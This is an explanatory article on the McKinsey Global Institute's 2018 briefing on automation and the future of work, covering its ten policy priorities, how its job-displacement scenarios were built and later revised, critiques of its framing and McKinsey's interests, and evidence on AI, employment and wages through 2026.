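# McKinsey Global Institute's "AI, Automation, and the Future of Work: Ten Things to Solve For" (2018)

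## The June 2018 briefing and its ten priorities

McKinsey Global Institute's *AI, automation, and the future of work* (2018), subtitled "Ten things to solve for", is a short briefing on how automation will affect employment and how governments and companies should respond. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, and the firm's partners fund it. The briefing takes most of its employment figures from MGI's long December 2017 report, *Jobs lost, jobs gained*, and condenses that research into a list of ten priorities.

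James Manyika and Kevin Sneader wrote the briefing. According to WRAL TechWire, a North Carolina business news site, Manyika was then chairman and director of MGI and a senior partner in San Francisco, and Sneader, in Hong Kong, was McKinsey's global managing partner-elect.

McKinsey Global Institute prepared the briefing for the Tech for Good summit, which President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted over lunch at the Élysée Palace on 23 May 2018. Guests included Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Virginia Rometty of IBM and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Arab News, in *'There is no free lunch', Macron tells tech giant CEOs* (2018), reported that Macron asked the executives for "some commitments" in return for doing business in France. IBM announced about 1,400 French hires as he spoke, and Uber promised its European drivers better health insurance.

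The briefing is available as a PDF and a web page. The PDF has endnotes and a box on digital job platforms. The web page has charts instead of these and doesn't mention the summit, so someone who reads only the web page cannot trace a figure to its source or learn the occasion for the briefing.

### The argument

Manyika and Sneader begin with growth. In the United States and the major European economies, labor productivity (output per hour of work) grew by an average of 0.5 percent a year in 2010–2014, down from 2.4 percent a decade earlier, and aging populations were also slowing growth. They write that productivity growth could return to 2 percent a year over the following decade, with 60 percent of the increase coming from digital technology. MGI examined several hundred business uses of AI and estimated that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, could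 be worth $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion a year.

Machines could displace about 15 percent of the world's workforce by 2030 in MGI's middle scenario, although the range runs from almost nobody to 30 percent. In most scenarios, new jobs more than make up for these losses because incomes rise, older populations need more healthcare, and countries build infrastructure. But the largest group of jobs will survive in a different form. Few occupations consist entirely of tasks that a machine can do, so most workers will hand over part of their job and keep the rest. At Amazon, people who used to lift and stack objects were already monitoring robotic arms and clearing blockages. A cashier might help customers use the self-checkout machine instead.

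There will be enough work, "barring extreme scenarios", but the hard part is getting people into it. Some workers will have to move to a different category of occupation because demand in their old one has fallen, and the new job may be in another industry or region. Most will need different skills. Rich countries were badly prepared. Spending on worker training had declined for two decades across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, and help for displaced workers had shrunk as a share of GDP. Manyika was blunter in *Future of Work and the work we must do now*, a post he wrote after the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019. On most of these transitions, he wrote, "we start in a hole". He also cautioned that the optimistic balance of jobs is a national total, so nursing vacancies three states away don't help a county that loses its factory.

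The briefing is less optimistic about pay. Many middle-wage jobs in advanced economies, such as those in manufacturing and accounting, consist largely of activities that are easy to automate. The jobs that grow include both well-paid ones, such as medical and technology professionals, and lower-paid ones, such as teachers and nursing aides. The result would be wage polarization, with growth at the top and bottom and decline in the middle. This change in the mix of jobs could lower average wages even if no occupation's pay fell. In his Davos post, Manyika added that wages could also come under pressure within a single job, because a machine may take over the part that made the worker valuable and leave the less skilled part to the human.

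As a precedent, the briefing cites the Industrial Revolution, when British wages stagnated for about half a century while productivity rose. Manyika and Sneader call this "Engels' Pause" and credit the German philosopher with identifying it. That is a little misleading, because Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845, before the pause had ended, and the economic historian Robert Allen later coined the term. The December 2017 report cites Allen. In "Engels' pause" (2009), Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages caught up after 1840. Allen argues that the new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income until investment had built up enough capital for wages to follow. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, find stronger wage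 growth in the same decades, so the length of the pause is disputed.

The comparison fits poorly with the text's optimism. Fifty years is longer than a working life, and a weaver who started work in 1790 did not live to benefit from the recovery.

### What the ten priorities ask for

The December 2017 report had ended with four areas for action: keeping economic growth strong, expanding retraining and skills, making business and labor markets more dynamic, and supporting the incomes of workers in transition. The briefing splits each into two priorities and adds two new ones, on redesigning work and using AI safely.

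The first priority is growth, which the authors call a prerequisite for new jobs. They ask for more investment, more demand and openness to automation, but don't specify who should do what. A later, related priority is more concrete. It proposes that governments consider spending more on things that are useful in themselves and also create work, such as infrastructure and adaptation to climate change, though it doesn't name a sum. The authors chose rewiring buildings and installing solar panels as examples because these are often middle-wage jobs, the kind that automation threatens.

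To make business more dynamic, Manyika and Sneader want new firms to form faster and large firms to face competition. They ask regulators and tax authorities for "simpler and evolved regulations, tax and other incentives" but mention no particular regulation or tax. For the labor market, they want better information about vacancies, better credentials and more use of digital platforms that match people to jobs, arguing that wages tend to rise when more people change jobs. They also list portable benefits, worker classification and unstable pay in the gig economy as issues to "solve for". They take no position on classification, although whether an Uber driver is an employee was one of the most contested questions in labor law in 2018, and Uber was making promises to its drivers around the time of the summit.

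Two of the ten priorities concern skills. One is for schools, training providers and employers to teach more science and mathematics, along with creativity, critical thinking and lifelong learning. That advice is generic, and the priority on human capital has more substance. Under it, governments would reverse the fall in public spending on training and give companies tax benefits for investing in workers, much as they already do for research and development. The tax benefit is the clearest policy instrument on the list. A finance ministry could start drafting from it, but would have to set the rate and define what counts as training.

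The briefing is very careful about incomes. It says that if automation significantly reduces employment or puts greater pressure on wages, ideas such as conditional transfers, support for mobility, universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions) and adapted safety nets "could be considered and tested". This is not an endorsement of basic income. The condition is odd, though, because a few paragraphs earlier the briefing says that automation will *likely* put pressure on average wages in advanced economies, so by its own forecast one of the two conditions will probably be met. The separate item on transition support, meaning help such as unemployment insurance and job-search assistance for people between jobs, has no such condition. It says countries should adopt the best existing practices and test new ones, but doesn't specify which practices those are.

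The first of the new priorities, redesigning work, is mainly for employers, who should design workplaces and workflows so that people can work safely beside machines. The item also mentions companies becoming more "agile and nonhierarchical", which is consultants' language and has little to do with automation.

The final priority is to embrace AI and automation safely, and it draws on the briefing's earlier account of what AI could not yet do. The briefing names two technical limits: the need for massive training data and the difficulty of "generalizing", or making a system that works in one setting work in another. It was also hard to explain why a machine-learning system had reached a particular decision, which matters most in lending and law, and training data and algorithms could be biased. The briefing adds privacy, security and malicious use, and praises the European Union's new General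 Data Protection Regulation for giving people more rights over their data. This list is reasonable for 2018, but it is heavily weighted toward data and omits systems that pursue something other than what their makers intended. The priority itself is thin, because policy makers, firms and individuals are all to "find effective ways" to deal with the risks, which leaves no one in particular responsible. Manyika seems to have noticed, since safe adoption is the only one of the ten priorities that his Davos post singles out as needing "a deeper discussion".

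No item on the list has a budget, a deadline or a named agency. More surprisingly, the list includes little for the people at Macron's lunch to do, even though he wanted commitments from companies. Most of the proposed actions are for governments, and when companies do appear, they are often recipients of tax relief. The summit itself later became more specific than the briefing. By the time of the French Presidency's *Tech for Good Summit Progress report* (2020), a working group on the future of work had promised to train at least 100,000 people in soft skills by 2022.

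### Should societies slow automation down?

Before listing the ten priorities, Manyika and Sneader argue that societies "should not seek to roll back or slow diffusion of the technologies", because automation will create the economic surplus that pays for a smoother transition.

This argument has some merit, since a policy that makes an economy poorer leaves less to share. But a surplus helps displaced workers only if somebody passes part of it on to them, and the briefing contains two cases in which nobody did. The first is Engels' pause, and the second is globalization, where the authors concede that governments did not adequately address the damage to wages and jobs. The argument also ignores speed, since someone can want a technology and still think it is arriving too fast for the workers it displaces.

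In "Inefficient Automation" (2022), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi model a firm that compares the cost of a machine today with the profits it will bring over many years. The workers it displaces need time to move into other occupations, and meanwhile they have little savings and cannot borrow much against their future wages. A dollar this year is therefore worth far more to them than a dollar in ten years. Because the firm ignores this, it automates faster than is efficient for the economy as a whole, and the result holds even for a government that does not care about inequality. The remedy is to slow automation only while workers are changing occupations. This case for intervention would disappear if the government could fully make up for the workers' inability to borrow. Real governments cannot, and Beraja and Zorzi find that slowing automation still brings gains when social insurance is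 generous.

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning start from inequality instead. Their paper "Robots, Trade, and Luddism", first circulated in 2018, examines how heavily a government should tax robots and imports when both widen the gap between high and low wages. An income tax can narrow that gap, but it also discourages work. A tax on robots narrows it earlier by changing the wages employers pay, so the government can rely less on the income tax. The optimal rates are small, roughly 1 to 4 percent for robots and about 0.1 percent or less for Chinese imports. They may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, so more disruption does not always justify a higher tax.

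The older objection to all such taxes comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn and consume but leave methods of production alone, because distorting production wastes output that the government could have shared out. Their result doesn't apply in the newer papers, which assume that governments lack some of the tools it requires. That assumption seems fair.

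The practical objections to taxing robots are harder to answer. Bill Gates proposed such a tax in 2017, partly to slow the spread of robots, and the economist Lawrence Summers replied that nobody can say what counts as a robot. Airport check-in kiosks and word processors also replaced workers. A tax on industrial arms would miss most software, and firms that pay it may lose their markets to foreign rivals that do not. Changing existing taxes would avoid some of these problems. "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, found that it does. The effective tax on labor was above 25 percent, while the tax on equipment and software had dropped to about 5 percent. Removing that advantage would slow automation somewhat without requiring officials to define a robot.

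The briefing's premise holds up well as a warning against bans, but it is too strong as a general rule. It is safest in a country that already gives displaced workers good support, and Manyika and Sneader report that most countries were cutting that support. Although most of this research appeared after they wrote, newspapers were already discussing the idea of a robot tax, and they dismissed all policies of this kind in two sentences.

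### What a labor organization put on its list

*Work for a Brighter Future*, published in January 2019, seven months after the briefing, made ten recommendations on the same subject. It came from the Global Commission on the Future of Work, led by Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Stefan Löfven of Sweden. The commission was part of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that governments, employers and trade unions run together.

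The two lists overlap considerably, as both include lifelong learning, support through transitions, and investment in areas that create good jobs. But the commission tends to declare rights, while Manyika and Sneader offer options. It calls for a universal entitlement to lifelong learning and for social protection that covers everyone from birth to old age. Its proposed "Universal Labour Guarantee" would give all workers, whatever their contract, basic rights, an adequate living wage, limits on working hours and safe workplaces. This in effect answers the question of worker classification, which the briefing leaves open. The commission also asks for a measurable program for gender equality and for more control by workers over their own time, neither of which is among the briefing's priorities. It wants humans to keep the final decisions about work when technology is used, a principle it calls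 "human-in-command".

The briefing and the commission differ most on representation. The commission's seventh recommendation is that governments actively promote the collective representation of workers and employers. The briefing does not mention trade unions or collective bargaining, even when it discusses redesigning work, where one would expect workers to have some say. The difference is unsurprising, since the agency behind the commission has unions on its governing body and McKinsey's clients are employers.

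How much the omission matters depends partly on why Engels' pause ended. If Allen is right that wages recovered once investment had caught up, then growth and patience may be enough, and the briefing has its priorities in roughly the right order. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that British workers began to share in the gains when two conditions were both met: technology created new kinds of work for them, and unions and political reform gave them the power to demand a share. If they are right, the briefing leaves out one of the conditions for the good outcome it describes.

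### McKinsey's interest in the answer

McKinsey sells companies advice on how to automate, so it has a commercial interest in the briefing's recommendations that governments not slow automation and that they subsidize the training that goes with it. MGI routinely states that the firm's partners pay for its research and that no business, government or other institution commissions it. That addresses the suspicion that a client bought the conclusions, but not the firm's own stake in them. The firm's incoming head was also one of the briefing's two authors.

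Emmanuel Duplessy, a member of the French National Assembly, examined the presidency's use of consulting firms for a parliamentary opinion on the 2025 budget. Duplessy (2024), in *Pouvoirs publics*, found that McKinsey had helped to organize the Tech for Good summit without payment in 2018, when Manyika and Sneader wrote for it, and again in 2019 and 2020. He quotes an earlier Senate inquiry according to which nobody signed a contract defining McKinsey's role in 2018. He could not establish what the firm did or how the presidency chose it, because McKinsey did not respond to his request. The presidency's progress report thanks McKinsey's teams for "methodological, strategic, and knowledge support" with the companies' 2019 commitments, and includes a postface by Sneader and the advertising executive Maurice Lévy. Macron signed the foreword to the French edition, *Sommet Tech for Good Rapport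 d'étape* (2020).

Two other firms that did similar free work for the presidency, Boston Consulting Group and Roland Berger, told Duplessy that it gave them welcome visibility, in some cases among companies that were already their clients. He recommended that public authorities stop accepting free work of this kind.

None of this is evidence that anyone manipulated the figures. MGI published a scenario in which machines displace 800 million workers, which is an odd choice if the aim is to reassure, although alarm can sell consulting too. The firm's interest is easier to see in the framing, in which companies automate as fast as they choose and the public pays for much of the adjustment. Many economists with no consulting business took a similar view in 2018, so the firm's interest does not prove the view wrong, but it is a reason to check the premise against work by people who had less to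 gain from it.

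## How the job scenarios were built and later revised

The briefing gives the results of the McKinsey Global Institute's (MGI) model but explains little of how it works. The explanation is in MGI's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), which compares the work that machines could take over between 2016 and 2030 with the work that growth and investment could create. It covers 46 countries that together produce almost 90 percent of world output, and looks most closely at China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico and the United States. MGI calls the results scenarios rather than forecasts and gives no probabilities for them.

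### From tasks to displaced workers

MGI divides about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 work activities, such as collecting data or operating machinery. For an earlier report, *A future that works* (January 2017), it listed 18 capabilities that work can require, including fine motor skills, logical reasoning and understanding speech, and judged how well existing technology performed each. It counted an activity as automatable if technology was good enough at every capability the activity required. The hours spent on automatable activities, called the technical automation potential, came to about half of all paid working time. Fewer than 5 percent of occupations consist entirely of automatable activities, but in about 60 percent of occupations at least 30 percent of the activities are automatable.

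That half is the share of work that machines could technically do, with no date given. Before they take it over, developers have to turn laboratory demonstrations into products, employers have to find the machines cheaper or better than workers, and regulators and the public have to accept them. MGI estimated how long this would take in each country. Wages matter a great deal, because a machine that replaces a worker saves more money in Japan than in India. In the midpoint adoption scenario, machines take over 26 percent of current work in Japan by 2030 and 9 percent in India. Japan also has more factory work that is easy to automate.

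The briefing's worldwide range for displaced workers runs from almost none (10 million) in the slowest adoption scenario to 30 percent (800 million) in the fastest, out of a 2030 workforce of 2.66 billion. MGI uses the midpoint between these scenarios, 15 percent or 400 million workers, for most of its results, but never argues that it is the most likely outcome.

"Workers" is also shorthand for the total of automated hours, converted into full-time jobs. The conversion rests on what MGI calls the "strong assumption" that every automated hour means one hour less work for an employee. If software takes over a fifth of the work of ten payroll clerks, MGI counts two displaced workers, even if the employer keeps all ten and gives them other things to do. MGI concedes that companies often do this, and points out that the number of US bank tellers kept growing for many years after cash machines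 arrived. Yet elsewhere in the same report it writes that 400 million to 800 million "individuals" could be displaced and need to find new jobs, which treats a sum of hours as a count of people looking for work. The assumption probably overstates displacement, and it fits badly with the briefing's argument that most jobs will change and survive.

Other errors could run in the opposite direction. McKinsey Global Institute warned that AI might improve faster than its experts expected, and named language understanding and generation as an area where this would speed up automation. Language was a good choice, since large language models arrived well before 2030.

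### Where the new jobs come from

MGI estimated new demand for labor from seven sources, counting buildings and infrastructure separately. In the trendline scenario, current patterns of spending and investment continue. The step-up scenario adds jobs that depend on choices not yet made, such as closing gaps in infrastructure or paying for childcare that families now provide themselves.

| Source of new jobs, 2016–2030 | Trendline (millions) | Added by step-up (millions) |
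|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes | 300–365 | none |
| Healthcare for aging populations | 50–85 | none |
| Technology spending | 20–50 | none |
| Buildings and infrastructure | 20–80 | 115–200 |
| Energy | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Paid replacements for household work | none | 50–90 |
| Total | 390–590 | 165–300 |

The two totals add up to the 555 million to 890 million new jobs in the briefing, which Manyika and Sneader describe as "more than offsetting" the jobs lost. Against 400 million displaced workers, that leaves a surplus of 155 million to 490 million. But the surplus includes the step-up jobs, so it assumes governments and households have already done much of what the briefing recommends in its call for more public investment. Counting only the trendline jobs, the result ranges from a shortage of 10 million to a surplus of 190 million, so "roughly offsetting, and perhaps more" would have been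 a fairer summary.

Under the fastest adoption scenario, the 800 million displaced workers outnumber all the trendline jobs, and the step-up jobs make up the difference only near the top of their range. This comparison overstates the shortfall a little, because MGI calculated the new jobs at the midpoint pace of automation. Faster automation would raise productivity and incomes, and so create more jobs than the table shows.

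People entering the labor force will need jobs as well as displaced workers. India's labor force alone grows by 138 million in MGI's projection. Together with the 400 million displaced, that makes 538 million people, which is above the middle of the trendline range. Some other workforces will shrink, including China's, but vacancies in China are little help to new workers in India. Of the six countries that MGI studied closely, only China and Germany create enough jobs on the trendline. The other four need the step-up investments, and the United States, Japan and Mexico also need new occupations to emerge.

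MGI also estimates that, if history is a guide, 8 to 9 percent of the 2030 workforce will be in occupations that did not exist before. That would add 210 million to 240 million jobs that are not in the table, enough to give even the trendline scenario a comfortable surplus over the midpoint. The estimate is based on research by the economist Jeffrey Lin, who found that about half a percent of American jobs each year were in new occupations. MGI extends that rate over the period and applies it to the whole world, which is a reasonable guess for the United States but less well supported for countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia.

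The largest estimate in the table, for jobs created by rising incomes, is the most doubtful. It makes up well over half of the trendline jobs and depends on outside forecasts that world consumption will grow by $23 trillion between 2015 and 2030, mostly in emerging economies. MGI notes that growth in nearly all advanced economies had fallen short of forecasts over the previous decade. It also calculated each source of jobs separately and did not model how the sources affect each other.

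### Who has to move, and what happens to pay

Most displaced workers in the midpoint scenario can find work close to what they did before. MGI counted those who cannot by sorting occupations into 58 categories and looking for categories where demand for workers would fall. It found that 75 million people would have to switch occupations in the midpoint scenario and 375 million in the fastest scenario, both with trendline job creation.

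Displacement only doubles between those two scenarios, while the number of switches rises fivefold. For example, in a category with 100 workers, rising demand might create 15 extra jobs. If machines take over the work of 20 people, five must leave the category. If machines take over the work of 40, 25 must leave, because the extra jobs still absorb only 15 people. The pace of automation therefore affects switching much more than the headline displacement figures suggest, which complicates the briefing's argument against slowing automation.

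In the United States, the range is from 16 million people in the midpoint scenario to 54 million in the fastest, out of a 2030 workforce of 166 million. The midpoint is about a tenth of American workers, and the often-repeated "up to a third" comes from the fastest scenario. In Japan, the top of the range is nearly half the workforce.

None of this shows whether people will get the new jobs, so MGI used a separate model of the whole economy, McKinsey's Global Growth Model, to study its six focus countries. The model includes the investment automation requires, the productivity it brings, and the labor it displaces. MGI varied how long displaced workers took to find new jobs. If everyone found work within a year, the countries kept full employment and wages grew faster than they would have without the extra automation. If some people took years, unemployment rose for a time and average wages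 were lower in 2030.

All six countries still ended at or near full employment, whatever the speed of rehiring. This is limited reassurance because models of this type generally assume that the labor market eventually clears. The wage result is more useful. But the researchers set the speed of rehiring themselves, so the model can show how much retraining and job-search help might matter but can't predict whether they will work.

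The evidence for wage polarization is thinner still. MGI sorted occupations by their *current* pay into the bottom 30 percent, the middle 40 percent and the top 30 percent, and counted where jobs would grow or decline. In advanced economies the middle group did worst. The effect on wages is an inference from this change in the mix of jobs, because MGI did not model how pay in one occupation would change relative to another. The pay gap could narrow if a sharp rise in demand for nursing aides raises their pay, or widen if displaced clerks crowd into the same work. MGI acknowledges this limit in its long report but not in the briefing.

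The briefing's advice on skills draws on another MGI paper, *Skill shift*, published in May 2018, which applies the midpoint scenario to the hours that workers in the United States and Western Europe spend using different skills. It projects that between 2016 and 2030, hours using technological skills will rise by 55 percent and those using social and emotional skills by 24 percent. Hours using basic cognitive skills, such as simple data entry, will fall by 15 percent, and those using physical and manual skills by 14 percent. MGI expected the fastest growth in advanced IT and programming, which could rise by as much as 90 percent. That forecast has held up poorly, and MGI later took a different view of programming.

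### Why rival estimates differ so much

When the briefing appeared, the best-known estimate of automation risk still came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they calculated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, based on each occupation's need for traits such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.

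Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini of the OECD reached a much lower figure in *Automation, skills use and training* (2018). They started from the same expert judgments but applied them to a survey in which workers in 32 countries described what they did. Two people with the same job title could therefore face different risks, for example if one spent much of the day advising colleagues. Nedelkoska and Quintini found that 14 percent of jobs across the 32 countries were highly automatable and another 32 percent could change substantially. In the United States, about 10 percent of jobs were highly automatable.

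MGI's estimate of about half is a share of working time, while Frey and Osborne's 47 percent is a share of jobs. In an economy with ten jobs where a machine could do half the tasks in each, counting tasks gives an automation potential of 50 percent, but counting jobs that a machine could do almost entirely gives zero. If instead five of the jobs were wholly automatable and five not at all, both methods would give 50 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement is about how automatable tasks are spread among jobs, and the OECD's survey is better evidence on that than job titles are. The survey supports the briefing's view that partial automation is typical.

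### What MGI changed later

Generative AI led the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) to revise its figures upward. In June 2023, it raised its estimate of the share of working time that could technically be automated worldwide from about half to between 60 and 70 percent. In a later revision for Europe and the United States, it estimated that up to 30 percent of hours could be automated by 2030 at the midpoint. In the 2017 scenarios, the figure was only 26 percent even for Japan.

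*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) then put the technical potential at 57 percent of US work hours, with 44 percent from software ("agents") and 13 percent from machines that do physical work ("robots"). The estimate includes technology that exists only in a laboratory and counts only paid work. The figure is lower than in 2023, despite two years of rapid progress. A note in the European edition may explain why. The potential shown there is the late, more cautious end of the experts' estimates, while the early end is still 60 to 70 percent of hours worldwide. If the US figure follows the same convention, 57 percent is close to a lower bound.

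The kind of work at risk has changed more than the total. In 2017 MGI considered predictable physical work and data processing the easiest to automate, and expected people to keep doing most work that applies expertise. By 2025 nonphysical work made up more than three-quarters of the US automation potential. Yee and colleagues list coding and accounting among the skills that could face the greatest disruption. Disruption might not reduce the number of programmers, but a student who took up programming in 2018 because of *Skill shift* would have had reason to feel misled.

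In September 2026, MGI published new job scenarios for the United States in *Workforce in motion*. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that automation will reduce labor demand by the equivalent of 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth creates more than 40 million. They estimate that about 11 million people, or 7 percent of current employees, would have to change occupation, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. They also expect the country to have more jobs in 2035 than in 2026 but fewer workers, because the population is aging.

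MGI's old range for people changing occupation was 16 million to 54 million, and the new range tops out at 16 million. The ranges are built differently, so this drop alone doesn't show that MGI has become far less worried. The old range ran from the midpoint scenario to the fastest and left out the slowest, while the new one has its base case inside it. The old range also covered 14 years, and the new one covers about 10. The old midpoint and the new base case both come to roughly 1.1 million people a year, but the upper end falls from nearly 4 million a year to 1.6 million.

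The definition of a switch has changed too. In 2017 MGI counted only moves between its 58 broad categories, whereas Ramírez and colleagues count any move to a different occupation after demand falls in the old one. Gioino (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* that about 770,000 people a year would move into an entirely different field, such as from retail to healthcare. That is 3.6 times the historical average, but slightly fewer than the 788,000 a year who did so between 2019 and 2022. The comparison is only partly comforting, because many of those people changed fields in an unusually strong job market.

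MGI's most important change was to drop the assumption that each automated hour removes an hour of work. MGI now thinks AI could automate more than half of American work hours over the decade, according to another *Fortune* article, *McKinsey* (Estrada, 2026). If 11 million people are 7 percent of employees, there are nearly 160 million employees, and automating half their hours would remove almost 80 million jobs under the old assumption. MGI now counts 36 million. If that count and the estimate of automated hours belong to the same scenario, more than half of the automated work no longer counts as lost jobs.

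The new approach is more realistic, since employers do reassign people and cheaper services do attract more customers. But the result now depends heavily on how much of the freed time MGI expects employers to fill with other work. With 36 million jobs lost and about 41 million gained, a modest error in that assumption would eliminate the surplus. Ramírez and colleagues now also expect growth partly from jobs that nobody can yet describe, and a shortfall in those might eliminate the surplus too.

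In the newer figures, the losses also fall lower on the pay scale. More than 70 percent of declining employment is in the two lowest wage fifths, mainly in office support, retail and transportation, and about 60 percent of growing employment is in the two highest. Gioino reports that lower-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-paid ones to need a new occupation. The 2017 analysis projected that middle-wage work would shrink while some low-paid work grew. Part of the difference comes from where MGI set the wage boundaries. The middle group in 2017 began at the 31st percentile, so a clerk just above that counted as middle-wage then but now falls in the second-lowest fifth. Even so, the problem in the newer figures, that low-paid people need to move up into work they are not yet qualified for, differs from the wage polarization in the briefing, which meant that a bookkeeper might have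 to accept a worse job.

The low-paid lose most even though software is advancing fastest in expert work. This result depends on an assumption about how employers will use the technology. Estrada reports that MGI expects AI mostly to help people in management and law, because their work requires judgment and accountability, while machines could take over about 80 percent of current hours in office support. If companies come to trust AI with more of the judgment, the losses could spread up the pay scale.

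Only one in seven of the people who must move has what Ramírez and colleagues call a direct pathway, a growing occupation they could enter with little retraining and no loss of pay. Almost half face large skill gaps, lower wages or the need for additional credentials. About 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. According to Estrada, the law requires it for 38 percent of growing jobs, and for the other 47 percent employers only prefer it and could drop it without a government program.

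## What has happened to AI, jobs and wages since 2018

### What AI can do now

In its 2018 briefing, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) listed managing people, providing expertise and dealing with stakeholders as the work hardest to automate, and expected demand to grow for programming, creativity and critical thinking. MGI counted progress in language among AI's "spectacular breakthroughs", but this did not change the order in which it expected tasks to be automated. Since then, AI has improved very quickly at work that people do on a computer, including much of the expert and creative work that MGI thought safest.

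*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a system that works through a task on its own, gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Trained evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

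In October 2025 the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5 percent on the projects. Less than eight months later the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A model that Anthropic released in November 2026 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. An agent with that score still fails on almost three projects in five, so a client would have to check all of them. The index leaves out projects that involve physical work or interaction with other people, so it can't be used to test MGI's view that dealing with stakeholders is hard to automate.

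Programming has changed as much as any skill on the briefing's list. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept AI-written changes, the new Anthropic model scored 49.1 percent, up from 32.4 percent for the previous version. In a May 2026 Platformer interview, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, Manyika, who moved to Google in 2022, recalled telling parents a decade earlier that an 18-year-old should learn to code. He said that "may no longer be true" because AI systems can now produce the code, but that demand for software developers was still rising. If so, the 2018 forecast may still be right about software developers, even though it was wrong about programming as a skill.

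The briefing mentioned misuse of AI only in passing. Anthropic now limits its new model's help with cybersecurity and biology because people could otherwise use it to carry out large cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

### Unemployment and layoffs

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, the same as in June 2018, when the briefing came out. But the rate fell in November because people left the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of jobs fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000.

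Economists disagree about why hiring stalled, and some explanations don't involve AI. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics argued that employers had nearly run out of people to hire. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The count includes only announced layoffs, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI.

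The count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too high, because blaming AI makes a company look better than blaming weak sales. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has suggested that some companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI rather than because AI does the work. His firm's monthly figures vary too much to show a trend. Employers attributed a record 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

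The AI boom has created jobs that have little to do with software. Goldman estimates that construction jobs linked to data centers are 319,000 above their normal trend. This fits the briefing's argument that investment creates work, although these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

Company surveys show a similar pattern. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's global survey expected AI to reduce their organization's head count within a year. A year later, only 14 percent reported a reduction, and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Yet the share expecting a reduction in the coming year rose to 39 percent.

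These percentages count organizations, not jobs, so a firm that cut 1 percent of its staff counts the same as one that cut 30 percent. They also rely on managers to work out what caused a change in head count, which is hard even with good data. And a survey of existing companies misses jobs at firms founded later.

Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg cites show 25 percent of US business establishments using AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. Businesses have been adopting AI faster and cutting fewer jobs than they expected. This is good evidence for the briefing's claim that adoption changes more jobs than it eliminates, at least in the early years.

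### Which workers have lost ground

*What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), an OECD study by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez, compared job growth in occupations that earlier research had rated at high or low risk, using data from 21 countries between 2012 and 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in the high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in the low-risk ones, and total employment rose in every country. This is close to what the briefing predicted, which was that automatable work would slowly become a smaller share of a growing total. But the study ends before the pandemic and before generative AI, and its risk ratings reflect what experts thought machines could do in the early 2010s.

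The most detailed evidence for the years since 2018 comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, then compared the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

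Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the others. This left their employment in the exposed occupations about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent in the whole sample.

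Nearly all of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to the model, and was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. An explanation based only on interest rates would not predict this difference.

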